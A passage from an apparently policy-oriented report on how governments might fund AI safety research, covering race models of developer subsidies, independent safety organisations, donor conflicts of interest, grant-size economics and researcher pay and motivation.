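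The fourth finding is that supporting the more careful of two developers can be worse than supporting the other. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, the funder should support the more careful one, but when their views are closer, supporting the less careful one can be better. Jensen and colleagues found a similar reversal when they defined the careful developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. A subsidy to the careful developer leads the other to cut corners to keep up. A subsidy to the less careful one relieves the pressure on it, and the careful developer is reluctant to sacrifice safety in response.

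The table below applies their equations to two invented developers, using illustrative figures. Either developer can cause a disaster. Winning is worth 1 to each of them, and in a disaster the careful developer would lose 0.5 and its rival 0.25. Computing power normally costs 1 per unit, α and β are 0.5, θ is 2, A is 3 and B is 1.

| Who gets cheaper computing power | Careful developer's chance of causing a disaster | Rival's chance of causing one | Overall chance of disaster | Cost to the funder |
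|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Careful developer, at half price | 8.0% | 9.1% | 16.4% | 0.07 |
| Rival, at half price | 7.7% | 9.3% | 16.2% | 0.07 |
| Careful developer, at 1% of the price | 6.8% | 8.9% | 15.1% | 4 |
| Careful developer, at 0.01% of the price | 3.4% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 215 |

At half price, the careful developer more than doubles its safety computing, but it also builds a stronger system and so becomes slightly more dangerous. Its rival, now less likely to win, moves some computing power from safety to performance. The subsidy therefore slightly increases the chance of disaster.

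The last two rows show how large a "large" subsidy may have to be. A 99 percent discount costs four times what winning is worth and barely reduces the risk. Getting the risk below 10 percent costs more than 200 times what winning is worth, so it would be far cheaper for the funder to pay the rival to leave the race. The costs would differ with other values, but the finding about large subsidies describes what happens as the price approaches zero, and few governments can afford a subsidy that large.

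The set of competitors in the model is fixed, so no one can be paid to leave. The model also has a single input, computing power, and assumes that the funder knows how careful and productive each developer is. In practice, developers would have good reason to exaggerate their concern for safety. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them mathematically.

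The subsidy in the model lowers the cost of performance work as well as safety work. A grant restricted to safety should do better, provided the developer doesn't cut its own safety spending in response. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later research should study contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheap computing power. Such contracts are probably the only sensible way for a government to subsidise a frontier developer.

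### Rewards, penalties and the pace of the race

Governments could penalise careless developers instead of rewarding careful ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in a model of teams racing towards a big prize. In each round, a team can take precautions or skip them. A team that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

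If careless teams move s times as fast as careful ones, private and public interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). For teams that move 1.5 times as fast, that range is 33 to 78 percent. Within it, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, but carelessness spreads because careless teams tend to win. At lower risks, the extra speed is worth the danger even for the group as a whole, and at higher risks, teams take precautions without encouragement.

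Penalties usually reduced carelessness more than rewards did in this middle range. But strong penalties discouraged fast work even when the risk was low and speed was useful, which rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high.

Jensen and colleagues cite this as a result about government taxes and subsidies, but in the model rival teams provide the incentives. A team gives up some of its own speed to slow down a careless competitor or to help a careful one. Teams that reward others remain rare, because a careful team does better by leaving the rewarding to others. A government outside the race wouldn't have that problem, but unlike the teams in the model, it often can't see whether a team was careful in the last round.

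*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that developers under pressure take more risks. People played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The players were not AI executives, but their behaviour matches the response that makes modest subsidies backfire in Jensen and colleagues' model.

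In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that adding competitors makes each of them race harder. This is a reason not to finance another frontier developer, however responsible its founders seem. In a scenario with three racing companies and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance to about 54 percent, while a common limit on research speed lowers it to about 4 percent. The starting figures are assumptions, but the gap suggests that grants to developers are a poor substitute for an agreement to slow down.

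Public funding for safety research might make it easier for AI developers to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two equally advanced firms that choose to pause when they are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, and to race when they are far ahead. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. If grants could raise that rate, firms might spend more time in the range where they choose to pause.

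Paying developers to report dangers can also speed up their rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a company that discovers a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals to competitors that the company has made progress. In the model, if rivals respond to only some warnings, a subsidy for reporting produces more warnings and makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel to a smaller group can reduce this effect, so a government that pays for warnings should consider receiving some of them privately.

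### The case for teams outside the race

Independent teams avoid much of this trouble because they aren't racing to win. Jensen and colleagues note that someone who cared only about safety wouldn't behave like the developers in their model. An outside team that published a useful method would in effect raise A, the productivity of safety work, for every developer.

Suppose a published method doubled A, the productivity of safety work, for both of the invented developers in the table. Each would keep part of the benefit for itself by cutting its safety computing by about a fifth. Even so, the overall chance of disaster would fall from 15.6 to 12.2 percent with no subsidy to either developer, a bigger improvement than the 99 percent discount achieved. Doubling A is a lot to ask of a grant programme, and the method helps only if developers adopt it. But the comparison shows why funding shared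 knowledge can be better than favouring one developer.

Independence also makes unwelcome findings easier to publish. A developer's own researcher may hesitate to show that the company's main safety method fails, while the same finding could advance a university researcher's career.

The main objection to funding outsiders is that they lack access to the strongest models. How much this matters depends on the work. A mathematician studying whether one AI system can reliably check another may need no access at all. A team building a monitor for the latest agents needs a lot, because a monitor that works on last year's agents may fail on newer ones.

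A government institute such as AISI could test an outside team's method on a restricted model and return the results without giving the team the model itself. AISI has priority access to leading models and more than 100 technical staff, some of them formerly senior at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developer would have to consent to the tests, and the institute would have enough staff to support only a limited number of teams.

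LawZero partly avoids the problem by building its own system, Scientist AI. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, run with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. This makes LawZero less dependent on developers, but far more expensive than a university team. It will still need to show that Scientist AI can restrain agents built by other people.

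LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure. Two governments may now become its largest funders, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has praised it for strengthening the country's own AI capacity. It is clearly independent of the AI companies, but its independence from its government backers will be tested if its research embarrasses them or conflicts with their plans for a national AI industry.

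Neutral researchers can also produce results that do harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. For example, a developer would not sell an AI agent that deletes customers' files once a week. If a new method reduced the failures to one a year, the developer might sell the agent to millions of people, and the total damage could rise.

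Guest and colleagues recommend licensing and other rules for risky releases, which a grant programme can't supply. They also suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national safety institutes. This would limit capability spillover, but fewer people could check the findings.

### Companies that build only safeguards

*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments create companies that work only on safeguards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The companies would be forbidden to build AGI themselves. They would make sealed test environments, automatic shutdown systems and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning. They would also attack models to find weaknesses, monitor them after release and certify them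 as safe. A charter like a central bank's would protect the companies from day-to-day politics.

The plan does well on neutrality, since these companies would have no competing model to rush to market. But the same organisations would both design safeguards and certify systems that use them. A company that had spent three years on a shutdown system would then decide whether it was good enough. Separate organisations should do the two jobs, just as a firm that sells accounting software shouldn't audit its customers' accounts.

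To secure access, the proposal would give the companies legal power to audit AI projects, demand changes and block unsafe releases. A grant can't confer that power, so the plan depends on legislation. Voluntary audits give inspectors less power. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan examines, six leading AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties. A developer that objected to an inspector's questions could stop cooperating and risk only bad publicity.

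Recruitment is another weakness of the proposal, which acknowledges that developers compete hard for the best researchers. Its timetable is also demanding, with national safety companies by 2026 and compulsory worldwide certification by 2030. LawZero, which has public money and a safety mission, is the closest to such a company so far, but its funding gives it no power to inspect anyone else's models.

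A government could still adopt part of the plan now by paying independent firms to build testing environments and inspection tools, which are useful without new laws. Certification could wait until a legislature creates the necessary powers. The government should also ask how each firm will earn money when the grant ends, because a firm that then depends on selling to a handful of frontier developers may soon lose its neutrality.

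### When AI companies help to pay

A public programme can take money from AI companies without funding them. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution would fund about twelve average-sized projects.

AISI has a conflict of interest because it tests advanced models, and some of the companies that make them contribute to the fund it leads. A funder that hopes for another donation may avoid funding research that would embarrass the donor, even if nobody asks it to. Applicants may also choose topics they think the companies will like. The companies can cite their donations, which cost them very little, as evidence of responsibility.

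OpenAI argues that its grant doesn't influence selection and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. This is fairly convincing for the first round, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced the money. It is less convincing for later rounds, when everyone involved will know who the donors are.

Advisers can have conflicts too. BABL AI's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK-Led Global Coalition to Advance AI Safety Research* lists Bengio, Zico Kolter and Shafi Goldwasser as members of the expert board that guides the project. Bengio founded LawZero, which seeks public money for its own approach to safety, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. These ties are not evidence of improper influence. People who understand alignment well enough to advise on it usually have ties to somebody in the field, so a programme that excluded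 everyone with such ties would lose much of its expertise. It can instead publish advisers' interests and keep them out of decisions that affect those interests.

Some critics worry more about national dependence. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, who welcomed the funding but warned against relying on foreign technology giants. Boost's company competes with some of those giants, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But the risk is real if a programme gets most of its computing power from one donor, who could withdraw it halfway through a project.

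OpenAI promised only money in its announcement and did not mention letting grantees study unreleased models, although the usual argument for accepting company money is that it also brings access. Governments can raise £5.6 million without help, so they should ask companies for access to their models, which only the companies can provide. A good agreement would give approved outside teams access to specified models for a fixed period, let them publish unfavourable results after a short security check, and give the donor no vote on who receives a grant.

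## Working out how large the reward must be

Mathematicians whose university already pays their salaries may give up very little by taking on an alignment project, while engineers who leave a frontier developer for the same project give up high pay and shares that may become far more valuable. Funders who want both kinds of team have to estimate what each would accept, starting with how a team decides whether to apply.

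### The participation condition

Let R be the *reward*, what winning is worth to the team members themselves in pay, equity (shares in a company) and useful support. M is the *mission value*, the income they would forgo to do this work because they believe in it or gain standing from it. O is their opportunity cost, what they give up if they win. They spend c in time and money to apply, and their chance of winning is p. R, M and O must cover the same people over the same period.

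A team that wins gains R and M and gives up O. A team that loses carries on with its alternative. Both have paid c. On average, then, a team gains by applying when

p(R + M − O) > c

Dividing by p and rearranging gives the smallest reward that will attract the team:

R > O − M + c/p

This is the *participation condition*. The first part, O − M, is the reward the team would need if the grant were certain. The second part, c/p, makes up for the chance of losing. A team that wins one competition in ten writes ten applications per grant on average, so each grant has to cover the cost of all ten.

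Suppose three researchers are considering a one-year project and could each earn £400,000 elsewhere, so that O is £1.2 million. They care about the work enough to accept £300,000 less between them, and the application would cost them £20,000. Their chance of winning is 7.5 percent, as in the first round of the Alignment Project, where about 800 applications led to the 60 awards that AISI announced in February 2026. The reward must then exceed

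£1,200,000 − £300,000 + £20,000/0.075 ≈ £1,167,000

About £267,000 of this, nearly a quarter, only makes up for the likelihood of losing. That part would be £100,000 at a success rate of 20 percent and £1 million at 2 percent, which is more than the researchers need for the work itself.

The p in the formula is the team's own chance of winning, which can be very different from the overall success rate. Good reviewing makes the best teams cheaper to attract because it raises their chance. If reviewers are good at recognising strong proposals, a strong team might have a 30 percent chance and need only £67,000 to compensate for the risk of losing. If reviewers choose almost at random, the strong team has the same poor odds as everyone else and needs the full £267,000.

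The condition also assumes that the alternative is still available to a team that loses. Often it isn't, because job offers expire. If waiting for the funder's decision means that losing teams end up in positions worth L less, the required reward rises by

L(1 − p)/p

If L is only £100,000 and p is 7.5 percent, this adds £1.23 million to the reward the three researchers need, roughly doubling it. A funder that decides before other offers expire avoids this cost.

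The application cost may be smaller than it looks. Myers (2022) found that scientists who spend more time raising funds don't spend significantly less time on research, which fits the idea that writing proposals has some scientific value. If half of the £20,000 paid for planning the team would have done anyway, c would be £10,000 and the allowance for losing would fall to £133,000. Such overlap is more plausible for academics, who plan research as part of their job, than for engineers applying for government funding for the first time.

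### Why research money doesn't count

A grant of £1.5 million is not enough for the three researchers if they have to spend £700,000 of it on computing power and equipment. That leaves £800,000 for their pay, which is less than £1.17 million, so they are better off staying where they are. The £700,000 pays for the project but doesn't make the researchers any richer, and their present employer probably supplies chips too.

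Funders can easily miss this because they announce the size of the grant, while the team looks at what it can keep. The average award from the Alignment Project, roughly £450,000, has to cover research costs as well as salaries. Even if the three researchers took the whole award as pay, they would get less than half of what they need.

Equipment and computing power count as a reward if the team values them for their own sake, as a group might if it could run experiments that no employer would allow. The size of that reward is their value to the team, which may be well below what the funder paid for them.

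### Why a low offer loses the best teams

Better applicants have better alternatives, so an offer can end up attracting mainly the applicants a funder least wants. Economists call this *adverse selection*. The table shows three teams of increasing ability, with the same application cost and success rate as before.

| Team | O − M | Smallest reward needed | Reward of £1 million | Reward of £1.5 million |
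|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | £0.3 million | £0.57 million | Applies | Applies |
| Strong | £0.9 million | £1.17 million | Stays away | Applies |
| Outstanding | £2 million | £2.27 million | Stays away | Stays away |

The funder and its reviewers see only the teams that apply. If the funder offers £1 million and receives hundreds of applications from competent teams, it may conclude that the offer is generous, even if better teams stayed away. The Alignment Project's 800 applications show that its terms suit many researchers, but not how many of the best people at AI companies considered applying and decided against it.

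Raising the reward to £2.3 million would bring in all three teams, but the competent team would then receive about four times what it needed. The funder could in principle pay each team its own minimum, but it doesn't know those minimums, and every team has a reason to exaggerate how good its alternatives are. Asking for recent payslips or a written job offer would help a little.

Paying more per team also means funding fewer teams. Suppose the budget is £27 million and each project needs £500,000 for research costs on top of the reward. The funder could support 18 teams at a reward of £1 million, or nine at £2.3 million. The higher reward is worth paying if an outstanding team achieves about 1.9 times as much as a competent one:

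(2.3 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.9

Without the research costs, the outstanding team would have to achieve 2.3 times as much. The more expensive the research, the stronger the case for paying well, since it makes little sense to save on the people who will use £5 million worth of chips. The argument depends on reviewers being able to pick out the outstanding team once it applies. If they can't, the funder pays the higher price and mostly gets competent teams.

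The ranking in the table also depends on mission value. If outstanding researchers care much more about safety than competent ones do, their O − M could be lower, and a modest offer would attract them. Whether higher pay changes the motives of those who apply is a separate question.

### How a larger reward worsens the odds

A better offer attracts more applicants, and unless the number of awards rises too, each applicant's chance falls. With 60 awards and N applicants, p is 60/N, so the allowance for losing is

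c/p = cN/60

At £20,000 per application, each additional applicant raises the reward every team needs by £333. If a more generous offer brought in 1,200 applicants instead of 800, the success rate would drop to 5 percent and the allowance would rise from £267,000 to £400,000. The strong team in the table would then need £1.3 million. A funder that raised its offer from £1 million to £1.2 million to attract that team would spend more and still fail to attract it.

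If there are many similar teams, they keep applying until the average gain disappears. With k awards, this happens when

N = k(R + M − O)/c

For a reward of £1.5 million and teams whose O − M is £0.9 million, N is 1,800 and the success rate is 3.3 percent. The 1,800 teams together spend £36 million on applications, which equals the total the 60 winners receive beyond what they would have accepted for certain. Cheaper applications wouldn't reduce the total spent on applying in this simple case, because more teams would apply.

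Real competitions are less wasteful because teams differ. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how American medical researchers respond when a funder asks for work on a particular topic. Myers shows in an appendix that if changing topic took no effort, scientists would crowd into whichever competition paid more until entering it was no better than entering the others. Because changing topic does take effort, fewer scientists switch, and those who already work close to the topic keep some of the gain.

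Scientists would accept one more competitor in exchange for an award about $80,000 larger, according to an early version of the same research, summarised in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019). That is close to the increase needed to keep each applicant's expected award the same. Applicants to these targeted competitions competed in groups of about 25 on average, and the average request was $1.87 million. A twenty-sixth applicant cuts everyone's chance of winning by about 4 percent, so the award must be about $75,000 larger to compensate.

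### What AI researchers give up

Public evidence on pay at frontier developers is patchy, but it shows that the sums are large. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of them had forgone packages worth several million dollars at AI companies. The article doesn't name the companies or separate salary from shares.

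METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, advertises a salary of $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff*, according to a job board's copy of the advertisement. Its *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with those at top AI laboratories. The range is therefore a reasonable guide to the salary a researcher would give up by leaving a company, but a poor guide to the whole package, because METR has no shares to offer.

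The table below uses these figures to estimate what three researchers would give up in a year. It converts dollars at the rate The New York Times used, about $1.34 to the pound, and keeps the earlier assumptions of £300,000 for mission value and £267,000 for the likelihood of losing. The $2 million package in the last row illustrates the low end of what "several million" might mean.

| What each researcher could earn elsewhere | Per person | O for three people | Smallest reward |
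|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's ceiling | £145,000 | £0.44 million | £0.40 million |
| Bottom of METR's range | £213,000 | £0.64 million | £0.60 million |
| Top of METR's range | £374,000 | £1.12 million | £1.09 million |
| A $2 million package | £1.49 million | £4.46 million | £4.43 million |

The Alignment Project's largest grants, at £1 million, could in principle attract the teams in the first two rows if research costs were low. For people with $2 million packages, such a grant covers less than a quarter of the reward they would need for one year. The fund can still succeed, because much of the work it wants is academic, and academics often have alternatives worth less than AISI's ceiling. But a programme on those terms is unlikely to recruit many senior engineers from frontier developers unless they have other strong reasons to join.

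Shares are the hardest part of O to estimate. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Without dilution, a stake worth £100,000 at the first valuation would be worth £22.5 million at the second. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that the decision "wasn't a trivial" one.

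Few people expected growth on that scale in 2023, and a team deciding today weighs only the gains it expects from now on. But a rule that makes recipients sell their shares adds those expected gains to O. For an engineer who joined a successful company early, the gains may be worth more than several years of salary. The rule may well be right, but the funder should count the lost gains as part of the price of attracting a team.

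Pay also varies a great deal between specialists. In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports offers of 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month, plus share options, for the most sought-after researchers. The average for developers of generative AI was about 46,800 shekels in the first half of 2025. A funder that offered the average could be offering the best people as little as about half of what they can get elsewhere.

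Globes also found that, besides salary, these researchers considered how interesting the problems were, whom they would learn from and how much computing power they would have. A public programme may be able to compete on some of these more easily than on pay.

### How much people will accept for work they believe in

AISI's staff show that mission value can be very high. Someone who leaves a $2 million package for $195,000 gives up about $1.8 million a year, which is six times what an entire team gave up for the mission in the worked example, ignoring the difference between dollars and pounds. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to return to better-paid jobs, perhaps with better prospects because of the experience. AISI's staff accepted the pay cut, but the New York Times also describes recruitment as a challenge for AISI, so plenty of others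 presumably decided that the sacrifice was too great.

A study of American biologists by the economist Scott Stern, whose method Myers (2024) describes in *The Economics of Science*, gives a less selective picture. Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist and found that jobs with more freedom to do science paid less. Comparing different people could make it look as though employers pay extra to let staff do science, because able scientists tend to get both better pay and more interesting work.

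In Stern's model, a scientist of ability γ earns γ in an ordinary job. In a job that includes scientific work, the wage is

w = γ + γ(φβ − α)

Here α is how much the scientist values doing science, β is how much the employer earns from it, and φ is the share of those earnings that goes to the scientist. Someone who would earn £100,000 in an ordinary job and values scientific work at £30,000 would accept a pay cut of up to £30,000 to do it. If the employer makes an extra £20,000 from the science and passes on half, the pay cut is only £20,000 and the wage is £80,000.

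When an employer also profits from safety work, a funder that looks at how much less safety researchers earn than their colleagues may underestimate how much pay they would give up for the mission. This doesn't justify offering the lowest pay they would accept, because the funder can't tell which applicants value the mission highly, and the others will leave.

### Whether money is really what is scarce

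METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough suitable researchers. It had 35 staff at the time, and she said it would ideally be many times larger. 金融界 reported the interview to Chinese readers in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), whose headline means roughly that AI safety can't fill jobs even at $500,000 a year. That figure matches the top of the range in METR's own advertisement.

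If Barnes is right, a public programme that offers larger rewards may simply raise the pay of people who already do this work. Suppose 100 people have the necessary skills and earn £300,000 each. The programme raises pay by 20 percent and draws in only five more. The total pay bill rises from £30 million to £37.8 million, so each additional researcher costs £1.56 million, even though each earns £360,000.

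METR's experience doesn't quite establish this, because its offer is still well below what some candidates could get elsewhere. Chris Painter, METR's president, acknowledged in the same interview that its pay is close to the companies' but comes without shares. By the participation condition, an offer that matches the salary part of O without the equity will attract only people whose mission value makes up the difference. Painter also thought that more company employees might join if clear regulation came into force. That suggests some qualified people would move on better terms, although Painter was not referring to financial terms.

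The jobs' requirements also limit the number of candidates. METR wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and it was mainly recruiting people to run and improve its evaluations, which takes more software engineering than scientific research. A good engineer in London or Toronto might have the skills but be unwilling to move.

METR has since offered more for at least one speciality. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post highly critical of the organisation, quotes a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating computer intrusions. The top of that range is 15 percent higher than in the earlier advertisement. The jobs are different, so the increase may reflect the market for security experts more than any general change in METR's pay.

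This argument depends heavily on how much time is available. Over six months, the number of people who can evaluate a frontier model is nearly fixed, and better pay mostly moves them from one employer to another. The public gains if they move from making models more powerful to making them safer, but gains very little if they come from another safety group. Over five years, pay also affects which skills students learn and whether good software engineers think retraining is worthwhile. Barnes's complaint is strong evidence about the next six months but weak evidence about the next five years, so a programme that has to show results quickly should take it more seriously than one that can wait.

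### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

Many of the people a safety programme wants to fund now work on something else. Myers's research on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, is the best evidence on what it takes to get researchers to change topics. Most NIH grants let scientists choose their own subject. The agency also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children.

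Myers compared the wording of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, using software that gives extra weight to rare terms, so two documents that both discuss "simian immunodeficiency virus" count as more alike than two that both mention "cells". The analysis covered calls from 2002 to 2009 and about 20.2 million pairs, each matching one scientist with one call. About one pair in 1,800 led to an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on how similar the call was to the scientist's past work and on the money available.

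Scientists know that a large pot of money will attract rivals, and some stay away for that reason. Ignoring this would make scientists seem to care less about money than they do. Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions to estimate how many rivals each would expect, and repeated the analysis with that number included. In one version, this raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 percent.

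Even after this correction, money mattered much less than familiarity. For a scientist to be indifferent between a familiar project and one that was a standard deviation less similar to their earlier work, the less similar project had to offer about four times as much expected funding. Dinerstein illustrates how small such a shift is with a researcher who tests a vaccine in one species of animal and switches to a different virus, keeping the same animal and approach. This changes similarity by about 30 percent, so Myers's *elasticity* is roughly 0.1, meaning that 10 percent more money shifts direction by 1 percent.

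The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that interest in a call falls steeply as scientists' work gets further from it. Being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile, which is still closer than most of the field.

Myers found that changing direction is expensive in both the early and published versions of the paper, but reached different conclusions about whether it is worth the cost. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, put the cost at an extra $1 million a year and judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be "quite similar". In the 2020 version, Myers concluded that the additional costs may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue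 the targeted grants. A funder should quote the later conclusion and keep the word "may".

That conclusion is encouraging for anyone worried about adverse selection, but the applicants' publication records complicate it. Before applying, scientists who answered targeted calls had published an average of 17.3 papers as first or last author, about the same as the 17.5 for those who applied for open grants. Afterwards they published more, 10.3 against 9.0. Reviewers couldn't have spotted this difference by counting past papers, and part of it may have arisen because some topics were easier to publish on.

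Myers also found that targeted grants tend to be larger. Among scientists who won both kinds, first-year funding was about 22 percent higher for the targeted grant. This is expected under the participation condition, because a competition has to offer people more if it requires them to work outside their usual area.

Myers has given different answers on how long the change lasts. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a 2019 article for the London School of Economics, Myers wrote that the effects on what winners studied and how much they published faded after four to five years. Slides from a 2024 lecture describe the changes of direction as persistent. A funder has to keep paying to keep people in a field if the earlier account is right, but can treat the cost of moving them as a one-off investment if the later one is.

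The fourfold figure shouldn't be used in the formula for R without adjustment. NIH grants mostly pay for research, and a medical scientist who changes topic needs laboratory equipment, single pieces of which often cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning engineer who moves from making chatbots more capable to making them more honest can keep the same chips and most of the same software, so the change may cost much less. A cryptographer who has never trained a model would have more to learn. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may have avoided some of the topics because they were unattractive as well as unfamiliar. Neglected areas of AI safety could have the same problem.

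A funder can also reduce how far applicants must move from their current work. AISI's list of research problems, arranged by academic discipline, partly does this. Myers suggests a more direct method, a grant that simply lets scientists change what their laboratory works on. In 2019, Myers knew of no such grant, because funders almost always want research in return. Paying an experienced cryptographer's salary for six months to learn how AI models work, with no paper due at the end, would cost far less than quadrupling a research grant.

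## Whether higher pay attracts the wrong applicants

A reward large enough to draw engineers away from frontier developers may also draw people who care little about safety. They would do whatever the grant agreement tests and might neglect the rest, such as a tedious extra experiment that could show that their method fails. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports that policymakers often argue for modest pay on these grounds, because people who accept low pay must value the work for some other reason.

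But modest pay also keeps out committed people who have better-paid options. The table applies the participation condition to four imaginary researchers, ignoring application costs. Each applies if the pay plus the value they place on the mission is more than they could earn elsewhere.

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere | Mission value | Offer of £60,000 | Offer of £95,000 | Offer of £135,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
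| Able, committed | £100,000 | £50,000 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Able, uncommitted | £100,000 | £10,000 | Stays away | Applies | Applies |
| Outstanding, committed | £140,000 | £50,000 | Stays away | Applies | Applies |
| Outstanding, uncommitted | £140,000 | £10,000 | Stays away | Stays away | Applies |

Raising the offer from £60,000 to £95,000 lowers the applicants' average mission value from £50,000 to about £37,000, as those worried about higher pay predict. But a funder that can recognise ability will choose the outstanding applicant, who is just as committed as the only person who applied at £60,000. At £135,000, choosing for ability no longer ensures commitment, because outstanding people now apply for the money too. Generous pay is therefore safest when reviewers can recognise ability and the best people could still earn somewhat more elsewhere.

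Ashraf and colleagues use the same reasoning in their model, which assumes that ability and commitment are unrelated in the population. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, consider what happens if more able people also tend to be more committed. Suppose that people who would give up an extra £1,000 in pay to do the work can typically earn over £1,000 more elsewhere. A low offer then attracts mainly people with weak commitment and poor alternatives, and a higher offer also attracts people with stronger commitment and better alternatives. We can't tell from theory alone which of these patterns holds among AI researchers.

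### Whether payment weakens other motives

Money might also change the motives of people who were already committed. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides ways of influencing AI developers into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures, such as rules and payments, push developers towards safe designs whether or not they want to build them. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build safe designs, for example through professional norms, messages from people they respect, or stigma against careless work.

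Baum considers intrinsic measures at least as important as extrinsic ones, partly because developers' reactions can decide whether an extrinsic measure works. Dog owners mostly obey laws about cleaning up after their pets, although the police rarely enforce them, but a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning by turning it into a protest. Payment can cause a similar problem, which economists call *crowding out*, when a reward weakens someone's wish to do the work for its own sake. For example, a researcher who reported every flaw out of conscience might stop reporting some kinds once a grant pays for others.

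Baum argues by analogy and offers no measurements of AI researchers. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, a 2018 forum post that draws on Baum's paper, describes an opposite effect. When the law holds companies responsible for workplace accidents, they have a reason to build a safety culture, and new staff may keep absorbing it even if the law later changes. The post also warns that developers will resent rules they see as pointless, and suggests asking them which of their current incentives are bad and how to improve them. A funder could do this cheaply by showing researchers its draft tests before publishing them.

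Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, analyse how far an employer can rely on motivation instead of pay. In a simplified version of their model, a worker chooses an amount of effort e, which is also the chance that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains V and pays a bonus b, and the worker gets satisfaction worth m from having served the mission. The worker's best choice is

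e = b + m

and the employer, knowing this, does best by offering

b = (V − m)/2

as long as V is larger than m. If V is 1, a worker who cares nothing for the mission gets a bonus of 0.5 and succeeds half the time. A worker whose satisfaction is worth 0.4 gets only 0.3 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. Matching people to missions they believe in lets the employer pay less and get more.

Even a motivated worker costs more when they have a good alternative. If that worker could get a benefit of 0.4 elsewhere, the employer has to raise the bonus from 0.3 to about 0.49, almost what it would pay an unmotivated worker with no alternative. Motivation still lowers the bonus, since an unmotivated worker with the same alternative would need 0.89.

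The equations also show that the worry about money is justified when nobody can tell whether the project succeeded. The employer then can't pay a bonus for success, so effort falls to m, and an unmotivated worker does nothing useful at any salary. Commitment therefore matters most in the parts of a safety project that can't be tested.

Besley and Ghatak point out that a good match can also make an organisation resist new ideas. A team that joined a programme to pursue one theory of alignment may cling to it when the evidence favours another. Their earlier paper, *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services* (2003), discusses how decentralised services can raise productivity by letting motivated workers choose the missions they prefer. This is a reason to fund several AI programmes with different aims rather than one with an official view of what safety requires.

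### Experiments with real jobs

In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The programme advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

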